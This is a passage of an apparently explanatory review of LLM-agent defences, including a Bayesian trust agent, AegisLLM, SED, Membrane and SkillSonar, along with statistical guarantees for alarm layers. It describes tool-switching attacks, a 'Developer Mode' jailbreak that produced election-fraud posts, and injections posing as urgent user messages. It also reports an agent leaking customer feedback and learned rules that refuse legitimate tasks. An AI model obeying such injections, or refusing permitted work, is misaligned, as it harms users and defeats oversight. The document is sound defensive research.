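Singh and colleagues report an average reduction of 6.5-fold, the unweighted mean of the six ratios. The 14-fold result for direct queries raises this average considerably, while tool switching gets only a sixth of the weight despite making up a third of all the attacks. If we pool the attacks instead, the success rate falls from about 66% to 27%, a reduction of about 2.4-fold. The defence is still useful, but an operator relying on the 6.5-fold figure would expect far fewer attacks to succeed than actually do.

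In a tool-switching attack, the attacker words a request so that the agent picks a plausible but wrong tool. More than three-quarters of the attacks that still succeeded were of this kind. Singh and colleagues explain that the hostile and legitimate cases can look identical in the text. When they do, the likelihood ratio is 1, so updating at five checkpoints leaves the odds unchanged. Singh and colleagues recommend fixed controls instead, such as a list of permitted tools and a check on each tool's arguments.

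GPT-4o also judged every type of attack except tool switching, so the judge may have had the same blind spots as the trust agent. The researchers checked 750 verdicts themselves, which reduces this concern.

Legitimate use seemed to suffer little. On 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, a set of ordinary search queries, the relevance of the answers stayed at 0.93 out of 1. But few search queries look like attacks, so this is weak evidence of how well the system would serve a security analyst who asks about malware. The average response time rose from 2.6 to 8.6 seconds.

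### The attacker who can see the trust agent

Singh and colleagues assume that attackers can send queries and plant documents but can't see the trust agent or any model's weights. Their attacks were also fixed in advance, so they didn't adapt to the trust agent. Nasr and colleagues broke many published defences with adaptive attacks, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often than the table shows.

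Unlike a numerical belief, the trust agent is also exposed to prompt injection, because it is a language model that must read a hostile document to judge it. Singh and colleagues run it in separate memory and suggest using a different model from the protected agent, but it still has to read the text. If the text corrupts its summary, every later checkpoint in that query starts from the corrupted version. The researchers acknowledge that injected text might target the trust agent, and that an attacker who can see its prompt might optimise attacks against it, but they tested neither possibility.

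### When a risk score can serve as a probability

An operator can treat the trust agent's risk score as a posterior probability only if it is calibrated, so that, for example, about 20% of the items with a score of 0.2 are hostile. The 20% threshold in the session example also makes sense only for calibrated probabilities. Singh and colleagues did not test calibration.

A low attack success rate can't replace such a test. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a language model played repeated games against opponents with fixed strategies. When the opponent moved at random, the model recognised this only 26% of the time, yet it chose the best move 87% of the time because that happened to be the move it preferred when unsure. Similarly, a trust agent with poor beliefs could stop many attacks by refusing everything doubtful, but it would also refuse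 many legitimate requests.

Poker allows a direct test of beliefs because the correct probabilities can be calculated. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain collected 1,084 estimates by Llama-3.1-70B of its opponent's hand and compared them with two calculations, one based on the cards alone and one that also used the opponent's actions. The estimates were slightly closer to the first, so the model made little use of the opponent's actions. When it revised its estimates, the changes were three to six times too large and almost unrelated to the strength of the evidence (a correlation of about 0.06). It also gave the worst hands a total probability of 17%, when the correct figure was 66%. Ilanyan and Jain call this base-rate neglect, the failure to account for how common something is to begin with.

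The model underestimated the odds of the common hands by a factor of about 9.5. In a defence, the common case is a benign session. If a trust agent underestimated the odds of a benign session by the same factor, its probability of an attack after the first flag in our example would be 53% instead of 10.8%. It would then block every session flagged on its first turn, even though most of those sessions are benign.

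The study shows that a model can produce confident-looking updates that barely depend on the evidence, which is a good reason to test any model before trusting its scores. We can't conclude that MMA-RAG-T makes the same mistake, because the study covers only Llama-3.1-70B, which was released in 2024, and poker differs from security in many ways.

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied the same Llama model, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in three kinds of games with hidden information. They compared the models' stated beliefs with the beliefs a simple statistical tool could read from their internal activity. The internal beliefs were more accurate in four of five comparisons, so a written summary may leave out information the model holds internally. Even the internal beliefs gave too much weight to the first and latest observations, and they drifted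 further from Bayes' rule as the games went on.

Under Bayes' rule, the order of independent pieces of evidence doesn't matter. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) tested this on language models with mock trials. The models became much less likely to convict when weak evidence followed strong evidence. Telling them to follow Bayes' rule did not remove such deviations. A trust agent with the same bias might lower its suspicion after a few mildly suspicious items, even though each one should raise it.

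Models can also be far too certain about single pieces of evidence. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeated psychology experiments with GPT-4o and Claude. In one experiment, 99.0% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 95.6% of Claude's were infinite, which means the model treated the evidence as impossible under one of the hypotheses. No later evidence can reverse an infinite likelihood ratio. In another experiment, the models' final answers were close to what Bayes' rule gives for their own inputs, so their errors may come more from those inputs than from the arithmetic.

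### Written beliefs against explicit Bayes

*Belief-State Engine* (2026) argues that no amount of reasoning over text can recover what Bayesian conditioning gives automatically. If so, it might be better to use the language model only to estimate likelihoods, and then apply Bayes' rule to update the belief. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested this design on forecasting questions and found that it did worse than using a written belief.

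In Murphy's main method, the model keeps a probability and a list of evidence for and against, and rewrites both after each search. For the Bayesian version, Gemini 3 Flash rated from 0 to 10 how typical the search results would be if the answer were yes, and again if it were no. The likelihood ratio was the ratio of these two ratings, after a small adjustment to avoid zeros. On the same evidence for 80 questions, the main method scored 70.4 on the Brier Index, where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. The best Bayesian version scored 65.7, and ignoring the search results scored 63.1.

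That Bayesian version raised each likelihood ratio to the power of 0.35 to avoid counting overlapping evidence several times. In the session example, this would shrink a flag's likelihood ratio from 12 to about 2.4. Murphy chose the power using the same 80 questions, which should have favoured the Bayesian version, but it still lost, probably because the model guessed the likelihoods poorly.

How much a written belief helps depends on the model. Across 400 questions, it raised the score by 3.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash, but GPT-5.4 did no better with it. The written belief doesn't follow Bayes' rule. In one run, the probability fell from 0.65 to 0.28 at the last step without any new search result. In the 80-question test, the stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 8 percentage points on average, which might be good enough for a defence.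 But nobody wrote the web pages in those searches to fool the forecaster, as an attacker would.

A sensible compromise for a defence is to let the model gather the evidence and write it down, but not make the final decision. Sobotka and colleagues found that acting optimally on the models' internal beliefs would have improved the results in about 95% of games. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* reports a similar gap between the models' reasoning and their actions. An operator can collect risk scores on labelled traffic, measure how often each score corresponds to a real attack, and set the threshold in ordinary code. The operator has to repeat the measurement when attacks change. Another easy test is to present the same evidence in different orders, which should barely change a reliable score.

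### What AegisLLM's "Bayesian learning" learns

Some defences use "Bayesian" to mean something else. In *AegisLLM*, Cai, Shabihi and colleagues describe a defence with four components. An orchestrator screens each query and sends it either to a responder, which answers it, or to a deflector, which refuses. An evaluator then checks the answer and can send the query back for a second screening. Cai and colleagues write that "Bayesian learning" and automated prompt optimisation let the system refine its defences continuously.

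AegisLLM uses Bayesian optimisation, a way of searching for a good setting when running many trials is impractical. The method fits a statistical model to the scores of the settings tried so far and uses that model to choose the next one. Here, each setting is a prompt made up of instructions and worked examples, and the uncertainty is about which prompt will score best. The orchestrator gives only a yes-or-no verdict on each query and does not maintain a probability that the user is hostile.

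The search runs before the tests and needs labelled data. For jailbreaks, Cai and colleagues took 50 harmful prompts from the benchmark StrongREJECT and 50 harmless but suspicious-looking ones from PHTest. They used 20% of these for training and the rest to compare candidate prompts. They describe no step that collects live traffic, labels it and runs the search again. The second screening reacts to the current answer but doesn't change the prompts. AegisLLM is therefore a static defence once deployed, unless an operator repeats the search.

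The search seems to produce better prompts. In a test on hazardous knowledge with Llama 3 8B, it raised the share of dangerous questions flagged from 74.0% to 97.9%, but also raised the share of ordinary exam questions flagged from 5.4% to 8.3%. On the jailbreak benchmarks, AegisLLM roughly halved the unprotected model's harmfulness score, from 0.078 to 0.038, and fully refused 7.9% of the harmless prompts, up from 7.1%. Those benchmarks also supplied the examples for the search, so the test attacks resembled ones used in the search.

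Cai and colleagues also claim "adaptive resilience to evolving attacks". In their closest test of this, they took the 15 kinds of attack that worked best on the unprotected model and ran the search with examples of 5, 10 or all 15 kinds, using five examples of each. AegisLLM then refused 60.7%, 67.0% and 73.0% of attacks from the full set, and false refusals rose from 8.7% to 10.3%. So a new search can help against new attacks, including some kinds that were not among its examples. But someone must first notice the new attacks and label examples of them, and even with examples of all 15 kinds, AegisLLM failed to refuse more than a quarter of the attacks.

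## How do defences that store lessons from attacks work?

AegisLLM improves only when an operator labels new attacks and repeats the search. SED, the policy-memory system from the first section, learns from new attacks while it is in use. When its judge decides that an attack has succeeded, a language model writes rules that would have stopped it. SED adds the relevant rules to the agent's prompt when a similar request arrives.

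### From a successful attack to a rule

Le and colleagues publish the records of one example. A user told the agent to enter a fictional "Developer Mode" with no content restrictions, then asked for a persuasive post claiming that fraud had decided the 2020 US election. SED retrieved no rules for this request, and the agent wrote the post.

After the episode, the judge, a separate call to the same model that runs the agent, read the full record of the request, the agent's actions and any tool results. It labelled the episode harmful and noted the harm that resulted, how the attack worked and which passage showed this.

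Another model call, the synthesizer, turned this record into a rule. The rule applies to any request that tells the assistant to ignore its guidelines, adopt an unrestricted persona and produce content it would normally refuse. It also lists signs to look for and ways to respond, such as refusing the role play but still completing any harmless task inside it. The synthesizer can write up to three rules from one episode.

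SED keeps its rules in a tree, with general rules above more specific ones. To place a new rule, it compares the rule's name with the existing names. If none is similar enough, the rule starts a new branch. Otherwise, a language model decides whether to merge the new rule with an existing one, put it above an existing one as a more general version, add it to a family of related rules, or start a new branch. When a family grows, the model can rewrite the general rule above it to cover the new member. A general rule may catch a variant of an attack that no specific rule describes.

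When the next request arrives, SED converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for rules with similar embeddings. It picks up to three rules, with no more than two from one family, and adds the general rule above each. SED presents them in the prompt as mandatory security rules, but with an instruction that the agent apply a rule only when the request falls within its scope and asks for something harmful. When Le and colleagues recorded the memory, SED had retrieved the Developer Mode rule 303 times and counted 289 successes.

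Prompt injections make this search harder. It normally happens before the agent has read the malicious document, so SED has to find the right rule from the user's innocent request. On DTap, a benchmark of business and coding agents, SED searched again at every turn and checked each tool call before it ran.

### How well the rules worked

Le and colleagues tested SED against four other defences, starting each benchmark with an empty memory. The table shows attack success rates with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent. RedCode tests whether an agent will write or run risky code, and X-Teaming is a jailbreak in which several models plan a conversation and adapt it to the replies.

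| Test | No defence | Best of the four other defences | SED |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (prompt injection) | 49.0% | 3.7% | 0.42% |
| RedCode | 95.6% | 49.3% | 11.3% |
| AgentHarm | 42.6% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| X-Teaming | 50.0% | 35.2% | 7.8% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% | 79.7% | 17.8% |

The AgentDojo figure is probably too optimistic. Noor and Jiang found that the released test code used the benchmark's answer key, which no deployed system has. If the published figure came from that code, it measures how well SED works when it never learns from a mislabelled episode.

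AgentDojo's attacks may also be unusually easy to learn from. The two injections that Le and colleagues print from AgentDojo and a related benchmark, AgentDyn, are worded almost identically, as important messages from the user that the agent must act on first. One rule that recognises this wording could stop many attacks. On DTap, where a printed example looks like a routine sales email, SED lowered the success rate of prompt injections from 79–90% to 19–26%, depending on the type of agent.

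The results for X-Teaming and AutoDAN-Turbo are more convincing because both attacks adapt to the defended agent's replies. Le and colleagues also tested GuardAgent, which checks each proposed action against a fixed safety specification, using the same model as the agent. X-Teaming still succeeded against it 47.4% of the time, and AutoDAN-Turbo 87.8%. A second check by the same model therefore does not by itself explain SED's results.

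Against X-Teaming, SED's lead was much smaller with models that resisted more attacks without a defence. With Kimi K3 as the agent, X-Teaming succeeded 28.1% of the time without a defence, 13.9% with SafeHarbor (a guard with a store of rules written before deployment) and 10.5% with SED. With GLM-5.2, it succeeded 15.6% of the time without a defence, 10.1% with SafeHarbor and 8.5% with SED. The gap was much wider in some other tests with the same models. AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded against GLM-5.2 23.1% of the time with SafeHarbor and 7.1% with SED. When malicious users gave harmful requests to DTap's coding agent running on Kimi K3, they succeeded about 30% of the time with SafeHarbor and 4% with SED.

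To find out which parts of the memory mattered, Le and colleagues added them one at a time.

| Version | AutoDAN-Turbo | X-Teaming | RedCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 98.0% | 50.0% | 95.6% |
| Recalls past successful attacks | 42.3% | 19.7% | 25.6% |
| Also turns them into rules | 28.1% | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| Also organises the rules in a tree (full SED) | 17.8% | 7.8% | 11.3% |

Recalling past attacks alone produced 70% to 83% of the total reduction. Writing rules and organising them also helped in every test. Le and colleagues point out that these two steps condense what the agent reads, so a longer prompt can't explain their benefit. However, no version gave the agent a fixed set of rules written by people, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain requires learning from attacks.

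Some attacks succeeded because SED had no relevant rule to retrieve. Others succeeded even though the agent had the right rule in its prompt. For example, one agent for managing customer records sent customer feedback to an outside email address.

### Having rules and continuing to learn them

To measure what further learning adds, Le and colleagues froze SED's stored rules after the first 100 harmful behaviours in a series of X-Teaming attacks and compared it with a version that kept learning. GLM-5.2 was the agent and DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the attacker. Over the whole series, attacks succeeded 23.4% of the time with no defence, 13.4% with the frozen rules and 9.4% with continued learning.

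So 10 of the 14 percentage points came from rules that SED learned from the first 100 behaviours. The overall rates slightly understate the value of further learning, because they include those first 100 behaviours, when both versions were still learning. The percentages match 75, 43 and 30 successes out of 320, the number of HarmBench behaviours used elsewhere in the paper. If this series also had 320 behaviours, further learning stopped attacks on 13 more of the last 220, or about 6%.

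This was a single series, and results seem to vary considerably between runs. X-Teaming succeeded against undefended GLM-5.2 15.6% of the time in the main test and 23.4% of the time in this series. That gap is larger than the four points between the frozen and learning versions. The rules fairly clearly help, but more runs are needed to confirm that continuing to learn helps further.

All the attacks also came from one method. A frozen memory should do better when later attacks resemble earlier ones than when attackers switch to something new.

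### What legitimate users lose

On AgentDojo tasks with no attack present, the agent succeeded 89.7% of the time both with and without SED. When an attack was present, SED raised the share of legitimate tasks completed from 44.4% to 87.9%, because the agent no longer abandoned the user's task to follow the attacker. On AgentHarm's harmless tasks, though, the agent's score fell from 67.3% to 63.1% with SED.

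Le and colleagues examined this loss by applying rules learned from AgentHarm's harmful tasks to its harmless ones. SED had written 14 rules from 11 harmful episodes. With these rules frozen, the agent's score on the harmless tasks fell from 66.9% to 64.7%, and its refusal rate rose from 0% to 5.1%. On WildJailbreak, a set of chat requests, 40 frozen rules lowered the share of harmless requests answered from 97.6% to 96.0%.

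When SED kept learning during AgentHarm's harmless tasks, the score fell further, to 63.1%. Some of these tasks have a legitimate goal but include a step that looks harmful on its own, such as paying an investigator through a site on the Tor network. The judge labelled such episodes harmful, and the rules written from them blocked similar legitimate tasks. Further learning seemed to improve security in the X-Teaming test, but on these tasks it made the agent slightly less useful.

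Learning the rules also takes computation. The judge had to read all 1,424 episodes to find the 96 it labelled harmful, from which SED produced 23 rules. Le and colleagues estimate that the judge adds roughly one more reading of each episode. In DTap's coding tests, SED used fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes) than the undefended agent, because refusing a harmful task takes fewer steps than completing it, but this comparison leaves out the tokens used for learning.

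### Storing what to allow as well as what to block

SED learns only from episodes labelled harmful, so its memory has no examples of legitimate requests that look similar. Such examples would be useful in an AgentDojo task where the user asks the agent to pay a bill whose details are in a file, and the attacker hides a demand for money in the same file. A rule against following payment instructions found in files would stop the attack, but it would also prevent the agent from paying the user's bill.

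*MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard whose memory is made up of contrastive cells, each of which pairs conditions for blocking a request with conditions for allowing a similar one. In one example, the guard should block requests that use a fictional or research setting to obtain operational details about weapons, but allow brainstorming about defensive safety protocols. The guard classifies cells by attack strategy instead of subject, so the same cell can help defend against similar persuasion on other topics.

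Membrane learns from a harmful request paired with a benign twin, a harmless request that resembles it. The guard decides whether to allow or refuse each one, and both allowing the harmful request and refusing the benign one count as errors. A language model then decides whether to create, update or delete a cell, or to leave the memory unchanged. A second model call writes any new text, and ordinary code rejects cells that have the wrong format or nearly duplicate an existing one.

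When a new request arrives, Membrane retrieves up to 15 similar cells, and a model call filters out those that don't apply. The guard reads the rest before allowing or refusing the request. SED instead puts its rules in the agent's own prompt and relies on the agent to follow them.

In their main tests, Choi and colleagues trained the memory on examples of each attack and then froze it. On AgentHarm, Membrane refused 7% to 14% of benign tasks, while four other guards refused 28% to 85%. But it let through 53% of harmful tasks reworded with persuasion techniques, and more than 40% under two other attacks. Without a guard, 96% to 100% of attacks succeeded. These tests measured only whether the model described how to carry out a harmful task, and didn't require it to use tools.

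The evidence that pairing reduces false refusals is strong. When Choi and colleagues removed the paired learning, refusals of benign requests on AgentHarm rose from 6.3% to 26.2% on average, while attack success rose only from 25.9% to 28.3%. On HarmBench, these refusals rose from 3.5% to 15.3%.

In a separate test, Choi and colleagues left learning on and gave Membrane an attack it had never seen. They combined six attacks with two benchmarks to make 12 streams of requests. For each stream, they trained the memory on the other five attacks, then mixed the new attack with benign twins. Membrane decided on each request before learning from it. A reviewer model from a different family supplied the verdicts without seeing the benchmark's labels.

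Choi and colleagues found that Membrane had a higher F1 score than a frozen copy by the end of 11 of the 12 streams. This score combines the share of attacks blocked with the share of benign requests allowed. The largest gain was against persuasion attacks on AgentHarm, where attack success fell from 73.9% to 34.5%, but false refusals rose from 5.1% to 17.0%. False refusals rose at least slightly in 11 of the 12 streams.

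The F1 score gives the two shares equal weight, so a better score doesn't guarantee that learning helps a particular operator, especially one whose traffic is mostly legitimate. If we again assume that a missed attack does four times as much harm as a false block, learning in the persuasion stream reduces total harm only when more than about 7% of requests are attacks. If 1% are attacks, the extra false refusals would do about seven times as much harm as the prevented attacks would have done. Learning would probably cause fewer false refusals in real traffic, because most legitimate requests look less like attacks than the benign twins do.

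The benchmark also supplied Membrane with a benign twin for every attack, which a deployed system would lack. Choi and colleagues suggest that a model could write the twins during use, as one did for the HarmBench examples, but they did not test this on live streams.

### Lessons learned before deployment

A defence can learn from attacks but stop storing lessons once it is in use. *EvoDefense* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that rewrites each suspicious request as a defensive prompt, which summarises the task, lists the risks and explains what the protected model may answer. Another model scores the protected model's answer for safety. If the score is too low, the guard sees its failed attempts and writes a new prompt.

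During training, Li and colleagues collect better and worse defensive prompts and use them to change the guard's weights. At inference time, the weights are frozen and the system doesn't use the stored samples. It can revise its prompt several times for one request, but these inference-time updates don't carry over to the next request.

EvoDefense's main results come from a single round, so they don't test even that update. On Gemini 3 Flash, for example, the guard lowered the success rate of AutoDAN-Turbo prompts from 29.4% to 8.4% without revising anything. A separate test suggests that one revision often helps. The success rate of PAIR, another attack that refines its prompts automatically, fell on Qwen-7B from 8.1% after one round to 2.8% after two. More rounds brought little further benefit, with the rate at 3.4% after ten.

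*Defense-as-Skill* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes SkillSonar, a defence that stores its lessons in a document people can read and edit. It protects agents that load skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts for particular kinds of work. A malicious skill may seem harmless when the user installs it and cause an unsafe action only during certain tasks. SkillSonar is itself a skill, which the agent consults before a sensitive action to decide whether to go ahead, change its plan or ask the user to confirm.

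Yang and colleagues improved the document with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores many branching options and runs more trials on the promising ones. Each option was an edited version of the document, scored mainly on how many attacks it stopped and slightly on completed tasks, requests for confirmation and computation used. With GLM-5 as the agent, attack success fell from 48.2% to 10.4% on new attacks from the four risk families used in training. It fell from 60.6% to 11.5% on two families absent from training, so the lessons also helped against other kinds of attack.

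| System | Where it keeps its lessons | What changes in use |
|---|---|---|
| SED | A tree of written rules | The rules, after episodes judged harmful |
| Membrane | Cells with conditions for blocking and allowing | The cells, unless the operator freezes them |
| EvoDefense | The guard's weights | Only the defensive prompt, within one request |
| SkillSonar | A written document | Nothing, unless the operator repeats the search |

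The operator can test and review every lesson in a frozen document before it affects users, but the document, like AegisLLM's prompts, can't respond to new attacks by itself.

### How written rules differ from Bayesian beliefs

In the session example, one flag raised the probability of an attack from 1% to 10.8%, and the layer still allowed the session. SED has no such intermediate state. A rule is either in its memory or not, and its prompt labels every stored rule as mandatory, whether the rule is based on one episode or hundreds. Le and colleagues list one harmful episode as the default minimum for the synthesizer to write a rule, although they also list a batch size of five for the running system. Noor and Jiang needed only one episode to make SED write a rule that blocked legitimate requests.

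SED retrieves rules using similarity scores, which measure how alike two texts are, not how likely a request is to be harmful. It also counts each rule's successes. The Developer Mode rule succeeded in 289 of 303 uses, which would give a posterior mean of 0.95 with a Beta distribution starting from a = b = 1. However, Le and colleagues describe using the success rate only to trigger a rewrite when it falls below 40% after at least five uses.

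That test is unlikely to catch a useless rule. Without any defence, DeepSeek-V4-Flash resisted about 74% of HarmBench's fixed attacks, so a rule that did nothing could easily stay above 40%. A rule that caused needless refusals would probably do even better, because the judge checks only for harm.

The lack of a prior matters most when SED decides how broad to make a rule. Suppose a forged invoice tricks an agent into paying a stranger. One rule forbids payments to a new recipient unless the user has approved them, and a broader one forbids all payments to new recipients. Both rules would classify this payment as harmful. If they predict the attack equally well, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, so the attack gives no reason to prefer either. A Bayesian learner would then rely on its prior, which could reflect that most payments to new recipients are legitimate. In SED, the choice depends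 on how the synthesizer words the rule.

Membrane's benign twins provide some of the missing evidence. An approved payment to a new recipient fits the narrower rule but contradicts the broader one. Membrane can also rewrite or delete a cell after a mistake, but a cell has no field for how much evidence supports it. The guard therefore can't distinguish a cell based on one pair of requests from one that many pairs have confirmed.

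Written rules have an advantage over simple counts. A Beta score can record that an attack succeeded, but it contains no description that would help the layer recognise the next one. In the frozen-memory test, the rules SED had written from 100 behaviours also reduced attacks aimed at different behaviours. SED had to generalise well beyond the attacks it had seen, which can also produce rules that block legitimate work.

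## What is guaranteed when the attacker follows a fixed pattern?

Unlike rules written by a language model, such as SED's, a layer that updates a probability has mathematical limits on the mistakes it causes, provided that the attacker's behaviour follows a fixed pattern. The pattern can include chance. For example, a hostile session follows a fixed pattern if the detector has a 60% chance of flagging each turn, even though nobody can predict which turns it will flag.

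### What a wrong prior can cost

Before each turn, the layer in the session example implicitly forecasts whether the detector will flag that turn. The forecast averages the probability of a flag under the hostile and benign hypotheses, weighted by the current probability of each hypothesis. Statisticians call such a forecaster a Bayesian mixture. Log loss measures how bad a forecast was. If the forecaster gave probability p to what then happened, the loss is −ln p, measured in nats. A forecast of 50% for the actual outcome gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a forecast of 1% gives a loss of 4.61.

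Suppose the session is hostile and the detector flags the first four turns. A forecaster who knew the session was hostile would have put the chance of a flag at 60% on each turn. The layer starts with a 1% prior that the session is hostile, so it predicts the flags less well at first.

| Turn | Layer's forecast of a flag | Extra loss on this turn | Total extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6% | 2.38 | 2.38 |
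| 2 | 10.9% | 1.70 | 4.08 |
| 3 | 37.6% | 0.47 | 4.55 |
| 4 | 57.0% | 0.05 | 4.60 |

The total can never exceed 4.61 nats, however long the session lasts. The probability that the mixture gives to a whole record is a sum with one term for each hypothesis, so it is at least as large as any single term:

> P(record) ≥ prior(h) · P(record | h)

Taking the negative logarithm of both sides gives

> loss of the mixture ≤ loss of h + ln(1 / prior(h))

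With a prior of 1%, the last term is ln 100, or 4.61. The argument doesn't require h to be true, so the inequality holds for any sequence of events, even one an opponent chose. But it only compares the layer with its own hypotheses. If they all predict badly, the layer can predict badly forever without violating the bound.

Suppose an attacker follows one of 100 known scripts, each with a prior of 1%, and each script determines every move. Whenever the layer gives the actual next move a probability of 50% or less, it loses at least 0.69 nats. The bound limits its total loss to ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, so this can happen at most six times.

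The guarantee does not cover a hypothesis with a prior of zero, because ln(1/0) is infinite and no evidence can raise its posterior above zero. An operator can avoid ruling out unfamiliar attacks by giving 1% of the prior to a catch-all hypothesis. This raises the bound for each of the other hypotheses by only 0.01 nats, although the catch-all must still make predictions to be useful.

### How many innocent sessions the alarm will ever block

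An operator usually cares less about log loss than about how many innocent users the layer will block. The statistician Abraham Wald developed a test in the 1940s that controls this directly. It multiplies the likelihood ratios of successive turns, declares the session hostile if the product reaches an upper line A, and declares it benign if the product falls to a lower line B. For a target false-alarm rate α and a target miss rate β, Wald set

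> A = (1 − β) / α and B = β / (1 − α)

With targets of 1% and 5%, A is 95 and B is about 0.05. In the session example, two flags in a row give a product of 144 and a hostile verdict, while four unflagged turns in a row give 0.03 and a benign one. The true false-alarm rate can't exceed 1/A and the true miss rate can't exceed B, so neither can be much above its target. If the turns are independent once we know the type of session, no test with error rates as low reaches a verdict in fewer turns on average.

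However, Wald's test stops watching after a benign verdict, which would be reckless in a defence. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, describe tests that have no lower line and can continue for as long as the operator likes. They rely on an inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939:

> P(the product ever reaches 1/α | benign) ≤ α

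This holds because each turn in a benign session multiplies the product by 12 with a probability of 5% and by about 0.42 with a probability of 95%, which averages to exactly 1. The product therefore behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with one dollar and makes only fair bets. If the gambler planned to stop on reaching $100 and managed it more than 1% of the time, the average final wealth would be more than a dollar, which is impossible in a fair game. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) gives the simplest case, which is that the chance of ever doubling your money in a series of fair bets is at most 50%.

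The word "ever" matters because a defence checks the evidence after every turn. If a layer ran a separate test with a 1% false-alarm rate on each of 100 independent turns, 63% of benign sessions would trigger at least one false alarm. Scientists make the same mistake when they keep collecting data until a result looks significant, which the statistician Francis Anscombe called "sampling to a foregone conclusion".

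Ville's inequality also applies to the layer that blocks at a probability of 20%. With a 1% prior, the probability passes 20% when the product passes 24.75, so the layer will block at most 4.0% of benign sessions, however long they last. The actual rate, calculated directly, is about 1.6%, because a flag usually raises the product well past the threshold instead of exactly to it. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that an operator who can calculate the exact rate can use a lower threshold and catch more attacks with the same false-alarm limit.

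This guarantee depends on how benign sessions behave, not on how attackers do. The 4.0% limit holds even if attackers disguise their requests so well that the detector flags only 12% of hostile turns. But detection becomes much worse, because the product now tends to shrink in hostile sessions too. The 12% of turns that are flagged multiply it by 12, and the other 88% multiply it by 0.42. In this example, the product tends to grow only if the detector flags more than about 26% of hostile turns.

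The guarantee fails if the layer's model of benign sessions is wrong. If one flag raises the chance of the next to 50%, as with the nurse asking about lethal doses, more than 7% of benign sessions would cross the threshold because they are first flagged on turn 1, 2 or 3 and flagged again on the next turn. The guarantee doesn't require the turns to be independent, but the likelihood ratio for each turn must take the earlier turns into account.

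An operator unsure of the benign flag rate can use the highest plausible value. If some innocent users trigger the detector on up to 8% of turns, a flag should multiply the product by 60/8, or 7.5, instead of 12. The limit then holds for every user whose rate is 8% or lower. But two flags in a row multiply the product by about 56 instead of 144, so the layer reacts more slowly to attacks.

Ville's inequality doesn't apply to the layer that allows for a hijack between turns. That layer slightly raises the odds of an attack before every observation, so the odds tend to grow even when the session is benign. If it assumes a 1% chance of a hijack per turn, it blocks on almost any two flags within about five turns of each other, and a benign session produces such a pair after roughly 100 turns on average. A long enough benign session is almost certain to be blocked. The operator has to choose between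 limiting the chance of a false alarm over the whole session and responding quickly to a hijack after a long quiet stretch.

### When evidence overrides the prior

If one of the hypotheses is true and the others predict something different, the posterior probability of the true one approaches 1. This is easiest to see in the log odds of hostility, which rise by 2.48 with each flag and fall by 0.87 with each unflagged turn. The average change per turn is −0.70 in a benign session and 1.15 in a hostile one. By the law of large numbers, the change per turn over a long session stays close to these averages, so the odds of hostility roughly halve per turn, on average, in a benign session and triple in a hostile one.

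The prior's influence fades because it only sets the starting point. A prior of 10% gives odds 11 times as high as a prior of 1%, and that ratio never changes. But after ten typical benign turns, both probabilities are about 0.01% or lower.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a more general result in 1962, which QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains. Suppose two forecasters see the same data, and one, Q, has the correct probabilities. If the other, P, gives a positive probability to every event that Q considers possible, their forecasts of the entire future will almost certainly converge. The proof uses another fair game, the ratio of the probabilities that Q and P gave to the data so far. This ratio approaches a positive limit. New data then barely change it, so the two forecasters must be making nearly the same predictions.

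Two operators whose forecasts agree may still disagree about causes. In the tool-switching attacks that defeated Singh and colleagues' trust agent, hostile and legitimate requests could look identical, so the operators could agree on every forecast of what such requests will look like and never agree on how many are hostile. The theorem also sets no time limit for forecasts to converge, and its condition is stricter than it looks. A layer that considers only flag rates of 5% and 60% gives zero probability to a long-run rate of 30%, so the theorem doesn't apply if an attacker produces that rate.

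### When every hypothesis is wrong

A model is misspecified if none of its hypotheses is true. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior still ends up confined to a particular set of hypotheses, though it need not settle down within that set if there is more than one. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, gave conditions under which the posterior gathers around the hypotheses nearest to the truth. They measured distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra log loss from using a hypothesis instead of the true probabilities.

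The hypothesis closest to the truth can still lead the defence to trust an attacker. Suppose again that the detector flags only 12% of an attacker's turns, while the layer's only hypotheses are a flag rate of 5% for benign sessions and 60% for hostile ones. The benign hypothesis is 0.04 nats per turn from the truth and the hostile one is 0.50, so as evidence accumulates, the layer assigns an ever higher probability to the session being benign. At a flag rate of about 26%, the two hypotheses fit equally well and the posterior keeps swinging between them, a possibility Berk warned about. *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) gives conditions under which the posterior settles on a single answer even if the model is wrong, but that answer can still be the wrong one for a defence.

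Bayesian updating can also fail when the model includes the best curve but makes a wrong assumption about how the data scatter around it. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) showed this in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* by fitting curves to simulated data. The best curve was a flat line, which even the simplest model contained. But half of the points lay exactly on the line and half were scattered around it, while every model assumed the same amount of scatter everywhere. As the data grew, the posterior moved towards increasingly complicated curves, which predicted badly. When they made the scatter equal, ordinary Bayesian updating worked very well.

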